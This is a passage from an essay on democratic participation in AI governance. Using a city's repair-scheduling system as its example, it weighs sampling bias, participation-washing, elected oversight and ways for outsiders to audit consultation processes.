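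*The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, answers the objection that citizens lack expertise by giving residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts contribute within those limits. This division is useful but not clean, because constraints such as the 30-day limit also rest on causal beliefs. The data team therefore has to tell tenants what it expects a limit to cause before they choose one, and tenants have to be able to ask how the team knows. Records can show how many quick repairs fail, but not how many failures would be acceptable in exchange for shorter waits.

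### Why a larger sample is not a mandate

If the city picked 12 tenants at random and nine of them prefer lasting repairs, the share among all tenants could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. A random sample of 635 people, the number who completed the Utrecht survey, would reduce the random error to at most about four percentage points.

But that figure applies only to a random sample, and the Utrecht survey was open to anyone in the neighbourhood. Men, people over 45, homeowners, retired people and the highly educated were overrepresented, even though the researchers put flyers through doors in areas with few responses. Only about half of those who started the survey finished its two main tasks.

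Suppose 70% of homeowners and 40% of renters favour shared heating, and each group makes up half of a neighbourhood. Overall support is 55%. If homeowners make up 80% of the respondents, the survey will show 64% support, and a larger sample with the same mix would not correct the error. The analyst can give renters' answers more weight, but this works only if the renters who answered resemble those who didn't.

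Even a perfect sample would only be better evidence of what people value. A jury of 12 can decide a trial because the law gives it that authority, which a poll of 10,000 people lacks. Jauhar and colleagues describe Indian laws in which legislators settled in advance what authority affected people would have. One requires 80% of affected families to consent when the state acquires land for a private company's project with a public purpose. Another lets forest communities appeal twice against decisions on their claims to forest rights.

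The city council could do something similar by letting a panel of tenants, chosen by lot, make a clearly defined decision, such as which of two equally urgent jobs goes first. It could also ask the panel for a recommendation and vote on it. If the council does neither, the department should write "forty tenants told us" rather than "tenants have chosen".

Someone still has to decide who belongs to the group that the panel represents. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and a popular answer is that everyone affected should have a say. For the scheduler, that would include the owner of the flat below a leak, but for a chatbot used worldwide it would include too many people to manage. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that not everyone can take part, and want representative groups to do so instead. This is more practical, but someone still has to authorise the group, even if it resembles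 the public.

### Participation without influence

Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look more legitimate than it is. They point out that people already take part in machine learning by labelling images or solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, often without consent or pay. They distinguish this work from consultation, in which experts ask stakeholders for their views, usually in a short project. Where cities require workshops before they approve a building project, the workshops can be held just for show, with the experts ignoring the results. Sloane and colleagues contrast both kinds of participation with long partnerships that benefit everyone involved, which they consider hard to achieve in a company. Their paper illustrates its argument with examples, so it doesn't show how common participation-washing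 is.

They advise treating participation as work, by asking for consent and offering pay, and designing each consultation for its setting. They also note that software companies want to sell the same product in many places without extra costs, so consultation often stops after the early stages. If the supplier of the repair scheduler sells it to a second city, tenants there will live with compromises that people elsewhere made.

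Even people who attend every session may have no say in which problem is studied. In *A Constructive Approach to Participatory Computerised Modelling*, Gatzweiler, Antonaccio and Rutirasiri (2023) describe an exercise they observed, aimed at improving how health facilities and communities use resources during an outbreak. The organisers called it participatory, but Gatzweiler and colleagues say the organisers treated people as a source of data on behaviour and gave the community no chance to define the problem. This is the observers' account, and they don't name the project.

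The Utrecht project gave participants more control. They found the researchers' draft question too technical and changed it from which heating technologies to use to which way of using them would be most just. But they also insisted on limiting the survey to their own neighbourhood, although the researchers wanted to confront residents with the views of other neighbourhoods. Participants, like sponsors, can therefore narrow the question.

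Afterwards, the city government said the process had strengthened its mandate. But the government had helped design the survey, the respondents were unrepresentative, and the final group concluded that the government should do more steering. The city may well have gained better reasons for its policy, but it didn't gain a mandate from the residents.

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder, which Maas and Moreno Inglés apply to AI, ranks forms of participation by how much influence they give people. On the lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. Further up, officials consult people but can ignore them. At the top, citizens share the decision or make it themselves. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that real control includes the power to refuse a system and needs legal backing, which they call "participation teeth". They suggest new regulation and outside audits,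 and want researchers to explore other forms of ownership. In the repair case, the contract could let the council cancel without penalty if a tenants' panel rejects the system after its trial.

Consultation can still be legitimate when the city keeps the decision for itself. If it only wants to know where damp comes back, it can reasonably ask tenants, as long as it tells them officials will decide. Their answers remain good evidence of what happens in their flats even if officials ignore them.

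### Whether elected bodies should decide instead

The most direct attack on wider participation comes from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

1. The call for participation has weak grounds, because it does not respond to a real need for legitimacy.
2. It duplicates existing forms of governance.
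3. It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so it overlooks some problems and creates others.
5. It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it.

He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. *Power to the People?* (2022) is more favourable to participation but agrees that exercises run by private companies can't replace democratic politics, in which citizens have rights and officials answer to them.

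Maas and Moreno Inglés dispute the objection about legitimacy. As they present it, Himmelreich thinks that coercion or pervasive effects on people's lives could justify the burdens of participation, but that AI adds neither. On this view, AI is coercive only in areas that were already coercive, such as public administration, and its pervasive effects come from the structure of society. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that nobody can separate a system's effects from the society that uses it, and that people's inability to opt out is itself a form of coercion. This use of "coercion" is broader than the usual one, which is forcing someone to do something.

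That dispute hardly matters for the repair scheduler. The landlord is a public body, so it needs legitimacy whether or not it uses AI, and its elected council can provide that. Himmelreich's preference for existing institutions therefore seems right for the final decision. But participation is redundant only if the council considers the choices that matter. A committee that approves "repair software" as a budget line has not decided that a fault needs a score of 80 for a same-day visit. The department should put the target, limits and thresholds before the committee, together with the tenants' evidence and objections.

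Costs are harder to assess. *The urban right to AI* argues that cities already pay for consultation on roads and buildings, and that AI with serious effects deserves similar spending, scaled to the risk. It adds that cities should also count the repairs and lost trust that a harmful system would cause. That is a fair comparison, but it doesn't show whether consultation would be cheaper. Money alone also wouldn't remove the injustice that Himmelreich fears. If workshops take place in the evening, tenants who work nights or have small children will have less influence, unless the city pays for childcare and offers other times.

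Organised interests can also take over a participatory body. *The urban right to AI* acknowledges this and says training and explicit rules are necessary. An elected council faces similar pressure, but voters can remove its members.

Himmelreich's advice is harder to apply to a company that sells a chatbot worldwide, because no parliament represents all its users. If the company convenes its own panel, it chooses the public it answers to. The results can still be useful evidence, but the company should not present them as permission. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common arguments against democratising AI, while accepting that it may have drawbacks. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means. Himmelreich says the question is how to democratise AI rather than whether to, so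 he and his critics are closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

### Settling things beforehand or during use

*Co-Constructing Alignment* disputes the assumption behind all these arguments, that people can say what they value before they use the system. It argues that values depend on the situation and often become clear only when a system does something that conflicts with them. People should therefore be able to shape a system's behaviour while they use it, not just supply preferences for its training.

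The researchers ran four workshops with 12 people who used language models as research assistants. The participants experienced misalignment mostly as unexpected answers and breakdowns in the task or the social exchange, rather than breaches of an ethical principle. They wanted to understand and adjust the model's behaviour, and sometimes they chose not to use it at all. The participants came from the researchers' own academic networks, and the exploratory workshops did not test whether such adjustments improve anything. Still, the study makes it plausible that interviews held beforehand would miss some of what matters.

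These participants were also in a much better position than a tenant, because they could read each answer and reject it. The tenant sees only that nobody has come, and can't tell whether the scheduler assessed her leak incorrectly or gave priority to a home with a baby and no heating. She can't opt out of the system without giving up repairs. And because crews are limited, a correction that moves her up the queue makes someone else wait longer.

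*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) offers a way to analyse this, using the economist's distinction between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. An AI system can go wrong because its objective doesn't match what the principal wants, because the principal can't see what the system is doing, or because there are several principals who want different things. Fixing one of these problems doesn't guarantee progress on the others. For instance, showing the tenant why she is waiting would give her better information, but it wouldn't settle whether her leak should be fixed before her neighbour's broken boiler.

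LaCroix concludes that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. He thinks institutions have to keep answering it, and that affected communities need ways to contest the answers. This supports revising the objective while the system is in use, but through a public process rather than each user's adjustments.

Some decisions can't wait for that process. A later revision won't help a child who has already spent a night without heating. The contract also determines what the supplier records, so the city may be unable to check whether repairs last. The city can't wait for complaints either, since some tenants stop reporting faults. Before it starts, the city should therefore settle the constraints against serious harm, the data it will collect and the date of the first review. It can revise the weights, the score for a same-day visit and the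 wording of messages later.

The city should also decide in advance what would trigger an early review. For example, it could inspect 100 randomly chosen flats that the scheduler rated as low priority, and review the threshold if more than five had serious damp. Even if inspectors found none, as many as about 3% of all low-priority flats could still have serious damp. To prevent the city from quietly dropping a constraint when crews are short, only the body that set the constraint should be able to change it, in public and with reasons.

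### Questions an outsider can ask

A journalist, an auditor or a tenant who did not take part can judge much of this from documents. Delgado and colleagues (2021) offer five questions for people planning participation: why it is needed, what is on the table, who should be involved, what form it takes, and how power is distributed. An outsider reviewing the process later needs to ask how what happened compares with the plan.

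| Question | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who was missing? | The number of participants from each kind of stakeholder, with reasons for any gaps | A single total |
| What could participants change? | A dated list of open and closed decisions from before the interviews | A list that the team wrote after seeing the results |
| What did change? | The objective before and after, with the comments that led to each change | Thanks for "valuable input" and an identical formula |
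| Did anyone record dissent? | Rejected links, competing maps and the minority's reasons | One map and a claim of consensus |
| Who can reopen the decision? | The name of the body, the accepted grounds and a deadline for its reply | Only the supplier, or the department that bought the system |

An unchanged formula isn't always a bad sign, because participants may have agreed with the draft. The record of dissent should show whether they did.

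The Utrecht project does well on several of these questions. The researchers report which residents were underrepresented, admit that the survey left out the rest of the city, and give the wording of the main question before and after participants changed it. It does less well on dissent. One arrow stood for the whole group, so its final position doesn't show whether anyone still disagreed. Stakeholders also remarked that the survey respondents who most valued individual freedom were mostly climate sceptics, which doesn't answer those respondents' views.

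To reopen a decision, people need information as well as the right to do so, as San Francisco's experience with school assignment shows. The school board had the power to replace its assignment system, but did so only seven years after introducing it. In 2014, doctoral student Matt Kasman had used simulations to show district decision-makers that a proposed change to the priority rules would hinder equal access to education, and they rejected the change. Robertson and Salehi want families to be able to guide such analyses too. For the repair service, this would mean letting tenants test a different target on last winter's faults to see who would have waited longer.
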